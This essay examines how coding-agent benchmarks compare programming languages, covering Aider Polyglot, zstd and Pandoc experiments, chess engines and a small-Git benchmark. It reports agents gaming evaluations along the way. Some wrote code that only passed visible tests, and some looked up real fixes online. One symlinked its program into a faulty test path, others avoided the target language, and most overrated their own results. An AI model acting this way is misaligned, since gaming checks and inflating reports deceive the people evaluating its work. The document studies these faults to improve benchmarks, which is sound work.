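For another well-known multilingual test, the makers of the Aider harness drew on 697 exercises in C++, Go, Java, JavaScript, Python and Rust from Exercism, a programming practice site. As Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* describes, the model edits the files it is given, and the language's usual test tool, such as pytest for Python, checks the result. If the tests fail, the model is shown the errors and gets a second attempt. The main score is the pass rate after that attempt.

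Exercism offers many of the same exercises in several languages, so it would be easy to assume that the six languages share one set of problems. They don't. Aider (2024) gives the numbers:

| Language | Exercises |
|---|---|
| JavaScript | 49 |
| Java | 47 |
| Go | 39 |
| Python | 34 |
| Rust | 30 |
| C++ | 26 |

The exercise sets for different languages partly overlap. Harbor's list of the tasks, *aider/aider-polyglot*, has "wordy" in both Java and JavaScript, and "ocr-numbers" in both Rust and JavaScript. At most 26 exercises can appear in all six languages.

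The mismatch comes from how Aider chose the exercises. It ran seven models on all 697 and kept the 225 that three or fewer had solved, because all seven had solved 258 of them. It applied this rule separately to each language's version of an exercise. If five models solved "wordy" in Python but only two solved it in Java, Aider would keep only the Java version.

This selection is sensible for ranking models, since it leaves room for better ones to improve, but it makes the test nearly useless for ranking languages. By construction, the seven original models can average at most 43% on the remaining exercises in each of the six languages. A language in which the models did badly therefore has more exercises in the test rather than a lower score. Keeping an exercise in all six languages whenever it was hard on average would have avoided this.

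Like SWE-PolyBench's overall score, the headline score gives the most weight to the languages with the most exercises. JavaScript and Java together make up 43% of it.

### When every answer is right

Aider's selection was a response to a real problem. If the tasks are too easy, every score reaches 100% and any differences vanish.

In February 2026, a programmer gave ten models the first five puzzles from Advent of Code 2025 to solve in 12 languages: Python, Ruby, Java, Rust, Haskell, OCaml, F#, Elixir, Elm, Clojure, Racket and ReScript. Advent of Code is a yearly series of programming puzzles, each with two parts that have one correct answer each. A part counted as solved only if the model's first answer was right. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each solved all 120 parts.

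For these two models, the language gap is zero between any two of the 12 languages, but they may still be better at some languages than others. A model with a 75% chance of solving each part would get all ten right in a given language about 6% of the time, so ten parts are too few to rule out a sizeable weakness. A model that solves easy puzzles in Elm might also struggle with a larger Elm program.

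The weaker models' results did differ between languages. All ten models solved every part in Python and Ruby, seven did so in Rust, Haskell and Java, and only four in Elixir and ReScript. This order rests on one run per model and language, though it looks plausible because Python and Ruby have plenty of public code. It also depends heavily on how one part suits each language, since 23 of the 35 failures that the write-up locates were on the second part of the first day.

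ReScript also received help that the other languages did not. In the first run, one model out of ten completed all the ReScript parts. In the third run, after the programmer added about 150 lines explaining the language's syntax and standard library, seven models did. Only the third run counted, so ReScript's score is not comparable with that of a language like OCaml.

### Whole programs: a decompressor and a document converter

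Larger tasks leave more room for differences between languages. In August 2026 a programmer published two experiments in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, wrote the same program in many languages. They included C, C++, Rust, Haskell, PHP, Tcl, Clojure, assembly and J, whose very short programs are built from operations on whole arrays.

The experiments tested a common claim that dynamically typed languages are cheaper for AI agents because their programs leave out type declarations. Some earlier comparisons supported the claim, but one of them used programs of about a hundred tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Type declarations make up a large share of such short programs. In longer tasks, an agent uses most of its tokens for other things, such as reasoning, reading and fixing mistakes.

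The programmer wrote down several predictions beforehand:

- The general advantage of dynamic languages would not hold (95% confidence).
- J and similar "weird" languages would not come out on top (98%).
- Static languages would do somewhat better than dynamic ones at the highest effort setting (60%).

The first task was to write a decoder for zstd, a widely used compression format. Agents got the format's published specification and its list of corrections, but no tests or internet access. They worked at two effort settings, medium and ultra, and wrote 40 programs per language at each setting. Their score was the average correctness on 34 hidden test files.

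At medium effort, the claim seemed to hold. Among the more common languages, the dynamic ones were generally more correct and cheaper. This advantage disappeared at ultra effort, where a couple of static languages did best and static languages outnumbered dynamic ones among the better results. Even a careful experiment with 40 runs per language would have led to the wrong general conclusion if it had tested only medium effort.

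The second task was to write a copy of Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats such as Markdown, HTML and LaTeX. It came from ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents must rebuild existing programs without seeing their source code. Here the agents could also see a set of tests, but their score came from other tests that the programmer held back, because some agents had reached 100% on the visible tests with code that handled little else. When the prompt mentioned the held-back tests, scores on the visible tests fell and scores on the held-back tests rose.

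On Pandoc, too, the programmer found no strong relation between a language's type system and its cost or score. Rarer languages tended to do poorly on both tasks, and assembly did much worse on Pandoc than on zstd. Programs in more popular languages tended to be more correct and cheaper.

So the first two predictions were right. The programmer thought the results could not settle the third, but leaned towards calling it wrong. A reader of a draft had also predicted that dynamic languages would win on small programs and static ones on large programs. The much larger Pandoc task did not show this either.

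Clojure shows how one detail can decide a language's score. On zstd, 36 of its 40 medium-effort programs and five of its 40 ultra-effort programs failed some tests because they converted numbers to bytes with an operation that raises an error for any value from 128 to 255, half of the possible byte values. The error occurs because Clojure runs on the Java virtual machine, whose bytes go from −128 to 127. A decompressor handles the affected values constantly. Clojure did much better on Pandoc, a document converter that mostly handles text.

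This is an example of the effect that f(t, l) represents. Forty runs precisely measured performance in Clojure on zstd, but most of them hit the same problem, so together they amount to little more than one observation about Clojure in general. A different task could have caused a similar problem for another language.

Behavioural tests also miss some differences between languages. A quick check of the Pandoc programs found memory-safety errors, such as reading past the end of a table, in every C program and all but one of the C++ programs. The scoring tests had not caught these errors. Fixing them would have made the C and C++ versions cost much more than the Rust version, because Rust's compiler rules out most such errors, but the published scores don't reflect this advantage.

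The programmer also tried a third task, implementing a complicated board game from its rules. Agents scored close to zero in every language because the rules were ambiguous and their intended meaning sometimes differed from their wording. A task can therefore fail to show differences between languages because it is too hard, as well as because it is too easy. Some of the ultra results on zstd were already at the top of the scale.

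The two experiments refute the claim that dynamic languages are always better for agents. They are much weaker evidence about any single language, especially since the programmer fixed more than a hundred faults in the set-up and expected to have missed others.

### Thirty-four chess engines

A score with no practical upper limit would avoid the ceiling. Partly for this reason, Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, used chess engines, which are programs that play chess. Over two and a half months, Acher had Claude Code and Codex build 34 engines in 17 languages, from Python and Rust to COBOL, SQL, TeX (a typesetting language) and Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. Twenty-nine were built from scratch, and two of the other five were translations of an existing engine.

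The agents chose the design. Acher installed missing tools, passed on error messages and made requests such as "improve the Elo", but did not suggest algorithms. A check of 374 follow-up prompts found none that named an algorithm.

One measure that works for any language is perft, a count of all the sequences of legal moves of a given length from a given chess position. From the starting position there are 20 possible first moves, 400 sequences of two moves and 8,902 of three. An engine that gets a different count has a bug in its handling of the rules.

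The other is Elo, the rating used for chess players, which depends only on results. If an engine scores a share s of the points against an opponent, its estimated rating advantage is

Δ = −400 × log₁₀(1/s − 1)

Acher and Jézéquel had the engines play the same five reference opponents with the same time on the clock. An engine that scores three quarters of the points against an opponent is rated about 190 above it. About a dozen engines were too weak, or had results too one-sided, to be rated this way, so they also played each other, and a statistical model combined all the games.

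The agents produced at least one working engine in every language, so a pass-or-fail test would not have distinguished Rust from Brainfuck, but the ratings and costs differ. The table covers the engines built from scratch in the main part of the study. Costs are calculated at the same fixed price per token for both agents, and some engines lack a rating or a cost record.

| Group | Languages | Elo of rated engines | Median cost | Range of cost |
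|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Python, Java, C, C++, Rust, Ruby | 1346 to 2096 | $40 | $2 to $114 |
| Specialised | APL, Icon, Lean 4, Why3, Rocq | 686 to 1618 | $33 | $1 to $175 |
| Markup and query | TeX, CSS, SQL | 523 (SQL only) | $26 | $8 to $170 |
| Legacy | COBOL, x86-64 assembly | 1274 to 1403 | $182 | $66 to $474 |
| Esoteric | Brainfuck | 1299 (one engine) | $146 | $58 to $235 |

Acher and Jézéquel describe the programming language as a ceiling on an engine's strength. Every engine rated above 1900 is in Java or Rust, and no engine outside the mainstream group comes near that level. The evidence for a ceiling is strongest among the lowest-rated engines. Brainfuck has no direct way to look up a square on the board by its number, so each access takes about 20,000 characters of code, and one Brainfuck engine needed more than 30 seconds per move.

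Within the mainstream group, the language explains much less. The two Java engines are 587 points apart. Both C engines (1440 and 1402) rank below both Python engines (1616 and 1499), although the fastest C engine examines about 100 times as many positions per second as Python. C's lower ranking is probably due to what happened in those particular sessions.

One of the C sessions stopped after four prompts because the agent reported a rating between 1670 and 1972, but the engine was later measured at about 1400. Most agents overrated their own engines, typically by 200 to 1,100 points, because they played too few games, too fast. Acher and Jézéquel then restarted the other C engine with the same model and a more reliable way of measuring its strength. Its rating rose from 1415 to 1798 for about $30. This is a single run, but the gain is larger than most differences between mainstream languages.

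Median cost was sharply higher only for COBOL, assembly and Brainfuck, although the study reports that cost grows sharply as the language becomes more exotic. The specialised and markup languages cost no more than the mainstream ones, though their engines were usually weaker. The strongest engine, in Java, cost $2, while its translation into Rust cost $472. Acher and Jézéquel find that cost is more closely related to the number of rounds of testing and correction than to the language.

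Codex translated the strongest Java engine, rated 2096 Elo, into Rust and COBOL. The Rust version reached 1922 and the COBOL version 1404. The design, the agent and the approximate number of prompts were the same, so this 518-point difference is better evidence of an effect of language than anything in the table. Much of that effect is probably due to speed, since a chess engine playing on a clock does better if it can examine more positions. Elo measures finished programs the same way in every language, but it does not isolate how well the agent writes each language.

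The agents also sometimes avoided the language they were supposed to use. Early versions of one CSS engine handled the chess in Python with an existing library and used CSS only to draw the board. One of the Rust engines used a published Rust library for the board and the legal moves. Using such a library is normal in Rust, but that engine's rating of 1723 reflects other people's code as well as the agent's.

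Acher and Jézéquel list six confounders that rule out a causal ranking of the languages:

- The models know some languages better than others.
- Two sessions with the same prompt can take very different courses.
- Ratings depend on the compiler, its settings and the computer as well as the language.
- The budget was not fixed, and spending per engine ranged from about $1.50 to $474.
- Agents measured their own progress in different ways, and this affected when they stopped.
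- Slow languages make some advanced search methods impractical, so the features of an engine vary together with its language.

With one to three sessions per language, the study cannot separate these causes. It shows that agents can build a working engine in all 17 languages, but its ranking of the languages only suggests hypotheses to test in a controlled experiment.

### Control, realism and the number of tasks

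A task that works in every language has to leave out much of what makes the languages different in practice. Contest problems need only the standard library and do not test whether an agent can use a C# web framework, follow the conventions of an old Java codebase or deal with a C++ build system. An agent that scores very well in Go on Multi-LCB may still do badly when working on Go servers.

The larger tasks are closer to real programming, though still unusual. Programmers rarely get a specification as thorough as the one for zstd or a test as exact as perft. The agent also writes both programs from scratch, while most of the native tasks in the previous section involve changing existing code. Some problems also suit one language better than others, as logic puzzles suit Prolog, so even the choice of shared tasks can favour a language.

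Shared tasks are therefore no substitute for native Go tasks when a team is choosing a model for its Go servers. They are better evidence for claims that a model is weaker in Go than in Python, or that two models swap ranks between languages. The size of a language gap on contest problems should not be expected to carry over to everyday work, and the gap on native tasks is not reliable enough to check whether it does.

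The number of tasks limits the whole-program studies more than anything else. Suppose the gap between two languages varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 15 points, because some tasks suit one of them better. The average gap over n tasks then has an uncertainty of 15/√n points from this cause alone:

| Tasks | Uncertainty from task choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 15 points |
| 2 | 10.6 points |
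| 10 | 4.7 points |
| 100 | 1.5 points |

The 15 points are assumed, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Running the same task more times reduces only the error from random variation between runs. With 40 runs per language on a single task, that error is already small compared with the effect of the task itself.

The budget would be better spent on more tasks with fewer runs of each. A zstd decoder cost about $20 to implement. At that price, 40 runs in each of 12 languages cost $9,600 and cover one task, while five runs per language would cover eight tasks for the same money. Acher and Jézéquel suggest candidates including compilers, SQL engines, type checkers and programs that match text patterns, because their output can be checked automatically in any language. Thirty such tasks, with five runs in each of 12 languages, would cost about $36,000 if each program cost as much as the zstd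 decoder.

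## Making the tests, tools and rules equal across languages

Even when every language gets the same problem, a fault in the compiler, test script, time or memory limits, or harness can lower the score of one language alone. This happened in an experiment from March 2026.

### A small Git in 13 languages

In *Which Programming Language Is Best for Claude Code?*, Endoh had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort, write a simplified version of Git. In the first phase, the agent started from an empty directory and wrote the commands that create a repository, add files, commit them and show the history. In the second phase, it added four more commands, including `diff` and `checkout`. In each phase, Endoh prompted the agent to read a specification, implement it and make sure a test script passed.

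Endoh tested 13 languages, plus Python with the type checker mypy and Ruby with the type checker Steep. Twenty trials of two phases in 15 configurations make 600 runs. The specification used an invented hash function in place of Git's usual one, so no language could save work by calling a library. These are the main results:

| Configuration | Runs passed | Time, both phases | Cost | Lines of code |
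|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruby | 40 of 40 | 73 s | $0.36 | 219 |
| Python | 40 of 40 | 75 s | $0.38 | 235 |
| JavaScript | 40 of 40 | 81 s | $0.39 | 248 |
| Go | 40 of 40 | 102 s | $0.50 | 324 |
| Rust | 38 of 40 | 114 s | $0.54 | 303 |
| Python with mypy | 40 of 40 | 125 s | $0.57 | 326 |
| Lua | 40 of 40 | 144 s | $0.58 | 398 |
| TypeScript | 40 of 40 | 133 s | $0.62 | 310 |
| C | 40 of 40 | 156 s | $0.74 | 517 |
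| Haskell | 39 of 40 | 174 s | $0.74 | 224 |
| Ruby with Steep | 40 of 40 | 187 s | $0.84 | 304 |

Endoh, who is one of Ruby's developers and warns readers of that bias, concluded that Ruby, Python and JavaScript suit Claude Code best and that statically typed languages are 1.4 to 2.6 times slower and more expensive. But the results don't divide cleanly by typing, since Lua, Perl and Scheme are dynamically typed and all took longer than Go, Rust and Java.

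Three of the 600 runs failed, two in Rust and one in Haskell. Endoh noted that both languages are statically typed and have unusual concepts, such as Rust's ownership rules for memory. He said this might be coincidence, but added that types don't prevent all bugs. In one failed Rust run, the agent wrote that the tests were wrong. Endoh considered this a hallucination, since every other Rust trial had passed. InfoQ's *Dynamic Languages Faster and Cheaper in 13-Language Claude Code Benchmark* repeated his interpretation in April.

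### The agent was right about the tests

The programmer who ran the zstd and Pandoc experiments later checked Endoh's setup. One test looked for the finished program one folder too high, at `../../minigit` instead of `../minigit`. Nothing existed there, so the test failed no matter how good the Rust program was. The agent in the first Go run got around this by creating a link there to its own program. The link stayed in place, so from then on the test ran that Go program, whichever language it was supposed to be checking. When the programmer rescored each Rust run on its own program, Rust got a perfect score.

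The pattern of failures fits this explanation. Rust failed once in each phase, as it would if the benchmark ran every language once per trial and reached Rust before Go. The audit does not explain the single Haskell failure, but one failure in 40 runs is very weak evidence about a language.

Two other tests could not detect the errors they were written to detect. One of them, "checkout then new commit works", goes back to an older version, makes a new commit and looks up the parent recorded in that commit. The script then reports a pass whether or not the parent is correct, so the test can fail only if the commit command itself gives an error.

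The tests also missed a lot. Many programs left out large parts of the specification and still passed every test, which was possible because the agents could read all the tests. This makes both the pass rates and the cost figures less reliable, since a program can be short and cheap because its language is concise or because it does less, and the table doesn't show which. The version of Claude Code also changed slightly between runs, from 2.1.66 to 2.1.68, though this probably mattered much less.

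### How to find such faults first

The Centre for Software Excellence's *Before You Score the Model, Score the Benchmark* (2026) recommends two trial runs before testing any model. Submitting the known correct solution to every task should score 100%, and submitting nothing should score 0%.

FeatBench, a set of 156 feature requests in Python projects, came with correct solutions, but these passed its tests only 37% of the time on average. About a third of the tasks came from one project, Conan, and their solutions failed every time, apparently because of a build configuration problem. The team repaired the dependencies, changed how the tests ran, gave each task enough memory and dropped one task, after which the correct solutions passed 99.8% of the time. GPT-5's score rose from 21.8% to 41.0% after the first round of repairs, with no change to the model.

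A benchmark with several languages needs to run known correct solutions through its tests in each language. If correct Rust solutions pass 80% of the time and correct Go solutions pass 99%, the benchmark has a 19-point gap between the languages before any model is tested. In Endoh's experiment, running one correct program in any language would have revealed the wrong path on the first day.

Kusama, Nakashima and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-SWT-Bench*, made a similar check on Multi-SWE-bench and its Python tasks. They reran the reference tests with and without the real fix and dropped any task whose results were wrong or unreliable. This removed 169 of 2,132 tasks, including 119 of the 239 Rust tasks but no JavaScript or TypeScript tasks. Some of the losses may come from the team's own set-up, but they are still a reason to doubt the very low Rust scores on Multi-SWE-bench.

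The do-nothing run catches tests that pass on the old code, but it would not have caught Endoh's faulty commit test, because a missing program can't make a commit. Catching it takes a deliberately wrong program, such as a small Git that records the wrong parent. *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this method on a benchmark of 100 large changes to 29 big software systems. It turned the correct solutions into 1,688 wrong ones, each breaking a stated requirement. The original tests caught 61% of them, and with more tests added, the share rose to 96%. Computing this share for each language would show in which languages a pass is easiest to get.

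Weak tests can change a ranking of models. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches from the top 30 agents. The new tests rejected about 20% of the patches that the old ones had accepted. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

Errors can also arise when a benchmark reads the test results. Each language's test tool prints results in its own format, so almost every language needs its own parser, the program that reads this output. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that SWE-bench's parser had missed many tests even in Python. In all, the paper identified 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had counted as passes.

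Some tests have the opposite fault and reject correct work. *Harbor Index*, a selection of tasks from more than 30 benchmarks, excluded about a third of the hardest candidates as broken. Some tests from SWE-Bench Pro, for example, required log messages in a format that the task never specified. Running the reference solution does not reveal this fault, because that solution contains exactly those messages, but running a second correct solution that was written independently would.

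### Compilers, checkers and starting files

The programmer who audited Endoh's benchmark had similar trouble with the zstd experiment. A coding agent had written most of the set-up, and it treated the languages differently for no apparent reason:

- Agents writing Rust had no access to rustfmt, which formats Rust code, or to Clippy, which flags likely mistakes.
- The Haskell prompt told agents not to use `bytestring`, the usual Haskell library for raw bytes, and suggested alternatives. A decompressor does little except handle raw bytes.
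- Some languages had very old compilers. Zig, a young language that still changes a great deal between releases, was at version 0.10 from 2022.
- Some languages came with starter code for the decoder, and others did not.
- The assembly prompt promised a working debugger, but the debugger didn't work.
- The build instructions were vague, so reasonable choices by the agent could cause a failure at scoring.

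The programmer found about one such problem per minute of looking and fixed them before running the final comparison. Another was a test that about 10% of programs passed at the first attempt. The official zstd program also failed it, because the specification is ambiguous at that point, so the programmer removed the test.

A benchmark can give every language the tools its programmers normally use: a recent stable compiler, the standard build tool, a formatter and a linter, which flags suspicious code. The tools can't be identical across languages, since no version of Rust corresponds to a given version of Go. The benchmark should keep the same tool versions throughout the experiment and publish them.

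Turning an optional checker on or off can matter as much as the choice of language. In Endoh's results, mypy raised the cost of Python by half. It also raised Python's time from 75 seconds to 125, compared with 133 for TypeScript, so most of Python's lead disappears once both languages have their types checked. In a comment on the post, the Clojure developer Bruce Hauman raised a related objection about Scheme. Lisp-family languages depend on correctly matched parentheses, and he argued that any of them will do badly without a tool that repairs parentheses. People who use these languages with agents have usually built such a tool.

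The starting files can also affect the comparison. Endoh suggested that the first phase took longer in languages that needed configuration files, whereas a Ruby or Python program needed only one file. Java took 1.9 times as long as Ruby in the first phase and 1.3 times as long in the second, when a working project existed. However, Lua went from 2.9 times as long as Ruby to 1.2 times without needing configuration files, so they can't be the whole cause. A benchmark of code writing should give the agent a small project that already builds and passes one trivial test. If the agent starts from an empty directory, part of the score measures how well it sets up a project in that language.

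### Limits that slow languages can meet

A time limit that is the same for all languages can still favor fast ones if it is too short. In the zstd experiment, each test had a limit of 9,000 seconds and the largest file was 4 GiB, so a program needed to decode only about half a megabyte per second. Apart from infinite loops, the only timeouts at medium effort were in Clojure, J, Tcl, Factor and PHP, with one or two in each out of 1,360 tests. That is few enough to ignore, but a ten-minute limit would have made slow languages look incorrect.

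A sensible way to set a time limit is to measure how long a correct solution takes in the slowest language and allow several times that. The benchmark can then report timeouts separately for each language to show whether a low score comes from wrong answers or slow ones. Memory limits need the same treatment. One repair to FeatBench was to set the memory limit for each task, because some projects' tests ran out of memory.

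Compilation also uses up some of the agent's own limited working time. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety gave agents 100 minutes per task, with eight processors and 16 GB of memory. Peng and colleagues allowed six hours but ended any attempt that made no visible progress for an hour. Of the 100 attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol in the harness OpenCode, 49 left no record that the team could analyse, mostly because time ran out before the agent submitted anything. The same model had one such failure in Codex. A harness that handles long builds badly would fail more tasks in languages that compile slowly, though the team does not break these failures down by language.

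### Visible tests, the internet and the project's own history

Visible tests can lead agents to write code that does little except pass them, as in the Pandoc experiment. Showing the tests can also change how models rank, as Zencoder (2026), a company that sells coding agents, found by accident.

When Zencoder ran SWE-Bench Pro through Harbor, a system for running many benchmarks in a common format, a bug in the adapter connecting the two showed agents the tests that the fix had to pass and cut the task description to a minimum. Zencoder spent about $20,000 of its $50,000 budget on these runs. In the correct set-up, 15 models scored between 41% and 53%. With the bug, they scored between 33% and 79%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from fourth place to first.

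Zencoder argues that the faulty version is closer to everyday work, in which a developer sees a failing test and a short complaint. That may be true, but the company sells software for this kind of work. The bug also changed both the tests and the task text, so it is unclear from the results which change reordered the models. An agent's output revealed the bug, as with the fault in Endoh's benchmark. An OpenAI model wrote that the tests should not have been there and refused to continue. An objection like this in a log is worth checking even when all the other runs have passed.

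CAIS found that some agents looked up the real fix online or in the project's Git history, which still contained it in the original set-up. The team replaced the history with a single commit and blocked GitHub's addresses. An agent could still go to a package site, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript, and download a later release that contains the fix. This would not help agents equally in every language, because Python packages usually contain readable source code and Java packages usually contain compiled code.

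Cutting off the internet completely is the cleaner rule, but it has two drawbacks. The container must already hold every package the project needs, or the build fails in languages such as Rust, whose build tool downloads missing packages as it runs. Some tasks also lose essential information. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) found tasks that annotators had marked as clearly specified even though key details were behind links. Peng and colleagues copied such material into the task when they could get it and rejected the task when they couldn't.

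### The harness can reverse a ranking in every language

The harness also changes a model's score within a single language. In Peng and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 5 solved 8 of 25 Python tasks (32%) in Claude Code but only 2 (8%) in OpenCode. It also passed a smaller share of the individual tests in OpenCode, 51.7% against 78.5% in Claude Code, so a few narrowly failed tasks don't explain the gap. The order reversed on C and C++, but there were only seven tasks, of which it solved one (14.3%) in OpenCode and none in Claude Code.

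If these scores measured only ability in each language, Opus 5 would be much better at Python than at C and C++ in one harness and slightly worse in the other. The ranking of models can also change, as it did for Java in Li and colleagues' tests. A model that solved 20% of the Python tasks in both harnesses would rank below Opus 5 in Claude Code but above it in OpenCode. Across all languages, Opus 5 led in every harness that could run it, so a strong overall lead can hold across harnesses even when the scores for individual languages change.

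Kusama and colleagues provide a real reversal. They asked agents to write tests that reproduce a reported bug, with 40 to 45 tasks per language. MSWE-agent and MOpenHands are versions of SWE-agent and OpenHands adapted to several languages. These are success rates for two models in six of the eight languages:

| Language | MSWE-agent: GPT-5.6 Luna | MSWE-agent: Claude Sonnet 5 | MOpenHands: GPT-5.6 Luna | MOpenHands: Claude Sonnet 5 |
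|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 47.5% | 42.5% | 57.5% | 67.5% |
| Java | 55.0% | 42.5% | 50.0% | 37.5% |
| TypeScript | 35.6% | 22.2% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| Go | 33.3% | 17.8% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
| Rust | 53.3% | 44.4% | 44.4% | 71.1% |
| C++ | 25.0% | 17.5% | 35.0% | 42.5% |

Luna beat Sonnet in all eight languages in MSWE-agent, but in MOpenHands Luna won only in Java and Sonnet won the other seven. For Rust, someone who ran only MSWE-agent would recommend Luna, while someone who ran only MOpenHands would recommend Sonnet by a wide margin. The Java result is worth following up because Luna also won there when each model ran in its maker's own harness. But Luna's lead on the 40 Java tasks was five tasks in both MSWE-agent and MOpenHands and two in the makers' harnesses, so it could still be luck.

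Luna's best language also changed with the harness. It was Java in MSWE-agent, TypeScript in MOpenHands and Python in Codex.

One answer is to run every model in the same simple harness. SWE-bench does this on its Bash Only leaderboard, where each model gets little more than a command line. Such a harness is good for comparing languages because it has few tools that could favour Python, but it can favour some models over others. CAIS measured GPT-5.4-mini at 38.3% in a command-line harness and 50.7% in Codex, while Claude Opus 4.6 did slightly better in the command-line harness than in Anthropic's published figures. Running two harnesses and trusting only the rankings that agree costs twice as much, but it shows how much a result depends on the harness. A team that has settled on Claude Code or Codex can skip this and test in the harness it will use.

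A harness can also fail in only one language. The Centre for Software Excellence found that OpenHands copied each SWE-bench project to a new folder, but Python kept loading the package from the old one, so the tests ran the code without the agent's changes. Zencoder reports that some Go containers use musl, a small replacement for the usual Linux C library, and that the agents' programs do not always install on it. Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, crashed silently on some projects, which lowered its first scores by about 15%. Such failures cluster in particular projects and languages, so a benchmark that counts a crash as a wrong answer will make the model look weaker there than it is.

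### Code in another language

Agents sometimes solve a task by avoiding the language under test. In the first assembly runs of the zstd experiment, the agents wrote the decoder in C, compiled it to assembly and submitted the output, which made assembly look about as good as the other languages. Early versions of the CSS chess engine similarly relied on Python for the chess.

A ban on "other languages" is too vague to prevent this. The rules have to settle at least four points:

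- **Source code.** The agent must write the submitted code in the target language. The rules should say whether it may use a script in another language to generate that code, as agents often do with Python when the target language is rare.
- **Libraries.** "Standard library only" gives different amounts of help in different languages. Since version 3.14, for instance, Python's standard library has had a zstd module built on the C implementation, so a Python program could decode a file in a few lines. A benchmark should forbid any library that solves the task itself, in every language.
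- **Other programs.** The finished program must not start an interpreter or tool for another language.
- **Penalties.** A submission that breaks a rule should count as a failure, and the benchmark should publish how often this happens in each language.

The most reliable way to enforce the third rule is to build and score the program in a container with only the target language's tools. This container usually has to be separate from the one the agent works in, because many harnesses need Python for their own tools.

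Endoh's invented hash function solves the library problem but makes the task somewhat less realistic. He agreed with readers that access to good libraries is a major reason to choose a language. A benchmark that allows ordinary libraries measures the language together with its libraries. A team choosing a language for a new project needs that combined result, but it is a poor way to tell whether the model writes Go better than Rust.

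Banning other languages makes no sense for native tasks, because real projects mix languages. This mixing also means that tasks need careful language labels. Peng and colleagues label each task with the language of its project, and 18 of their 25 Python tasks come from CPython, the standard Python interpreter, whose core is written in C. Some of the gap between Claude Code and OpenCode on "Python" may therefore be a gap in C. Labelling each task by the language of the files that the reference solution changes would avoid this.

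## How much of a language gap comes from training data

A benchmark builder can give every language equal tasks, tests and tools, but can't control how much a model has learned from code in each language. This difference in learning is the usual explanation for a language gap. Li and colleagues found Java the easiest language overall and Rust the hardest, and suggested that the volume of training data might be the reason. But Java was the worst language for one of the models they tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet in SWE-agent, and Anthropic is unlikely to have trained it on less Java than Rust.

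Training data clearly explains the gap in the extreme case, since a model can't write a language it has never seen. How much of the gap it explains among widely used languages is much less certain.

### Nobody outside the laboratories knows the amounts

The leading laboratories do not publish their training data, and even makers of open models say little about it. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) wanted test files that their 18 models had not trained on, but only the documentation for LLaMA and StarCoder 2 showed which software licences the training code carried.

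Researchers therefore use stand-ins such as The Stack v2, a public collection of code that *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls the current industry standard. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) lists the collection's largest languages as Java (480 GB), JavaScript (277 GB), C++ (204 GB), Python (191 GB) and C# (166 GB). Smaller languages have far less code. *StarCoder* (2023) reports 60 GB of Python, 9 GB of Rust and 0.01 GB of Prolog in the training set of the first StarCoder model.

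Popularity is the other stand-in for the amount of training data in a language, and it doesn't always match the amount of code in public datasets. The Stack v2 holds 2.5 times as much Java as Python, but Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, counted more GitHub repositories in Python (21.5 million) than in Java (18.7 million). Popularity rankings also conflict. Ivanova and colleagues list TypeScript as sixth on GitHub and 37th in the TIOBE index.

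Laboratories also do not have to train on all the data they collect. The StarCoder 2 team cut Java and JavaScript to 200 GB each to make the amounts of data for the largest languages more equal, which nearly eliminated Java's large lead over Python. The team trained its two smaller models on only 17 programming languages.

Practice problems are even harder to account for. After pretraining a model on a large amount of code, laboratories train it further on problems whose answers a program can check. Some of the sets used for StarCoder 2 are public: 5,000 problems in Python, about 13,000 solutions in Python, C++ and Java, and more than 200,000 functions in Lua, Racket and OCaml that a program translated from Python and checked with tests. The leading laboratories generate their own problems, and outsiders don't know how many there are or which languages they cover. Most are probably in popular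 languages, and Python has the added advantage that its projects are easy to set up.

A model's training in a language can matter more than the volume of public code in that language. OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B solved 64% of Multi-LCB's contest problems in Python and 3% in Rust. Ivanova and colleagues report that it had no explicit training in multiple programming languages. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an ordinary code model of the same size, solved 27.5% in Python and 24.7% in Rust. The amount of public code in each language would not predict such different gaps for the two models.

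### Popularity and pass rates

The clearest correlation comes from Giagnorio and colleagues, who gave four models the same function-writing problems in nine languages. The table shows the four models' average results on the hardest of the three problem sets, which has 227 problems.

| Language | GitHub repositories | Average pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 21,500,000 | 77% |
| Java | 18,700,000 | 71% |
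| R | 981,000 | 56% |
| Lua | 517,000 | 63% |
| Haskell | 155,000 | 49% |
| Julia | 81,000 | 55% |
| Racket | 22,200 | 36% |
| Gleam | 2,900 | 0.5% |
| MoonBit | 400 | 0.9% |

The two rankings nearly match, with a rank correlation of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect match). One of the small exceptions is Lua, which scores higher than R with about half as many repositories. Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that Lua benefits from being more similar to Python. If so, how well a model writes Lua depends partly on how much Python it was trained on.

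Most of the correlation comes from the languages at the bottom of the table. Gleam and MoonBit are new languages with almost no public code from before the models' training, and most failures in them were syntax errors. Among languages higher in the table, the gap depends heavily on the model. The difference between Python and Haskell was 43 points for Qwen 3, 24 for GPT-4o and 5 for o3-mini. GPT-4o and o3-mini are both OpenAI models with an October 2023 training cutoff, so they were probably trained on similar amounts of Haskell, but o3-mini is a reasoning model and GPT-4o is not.

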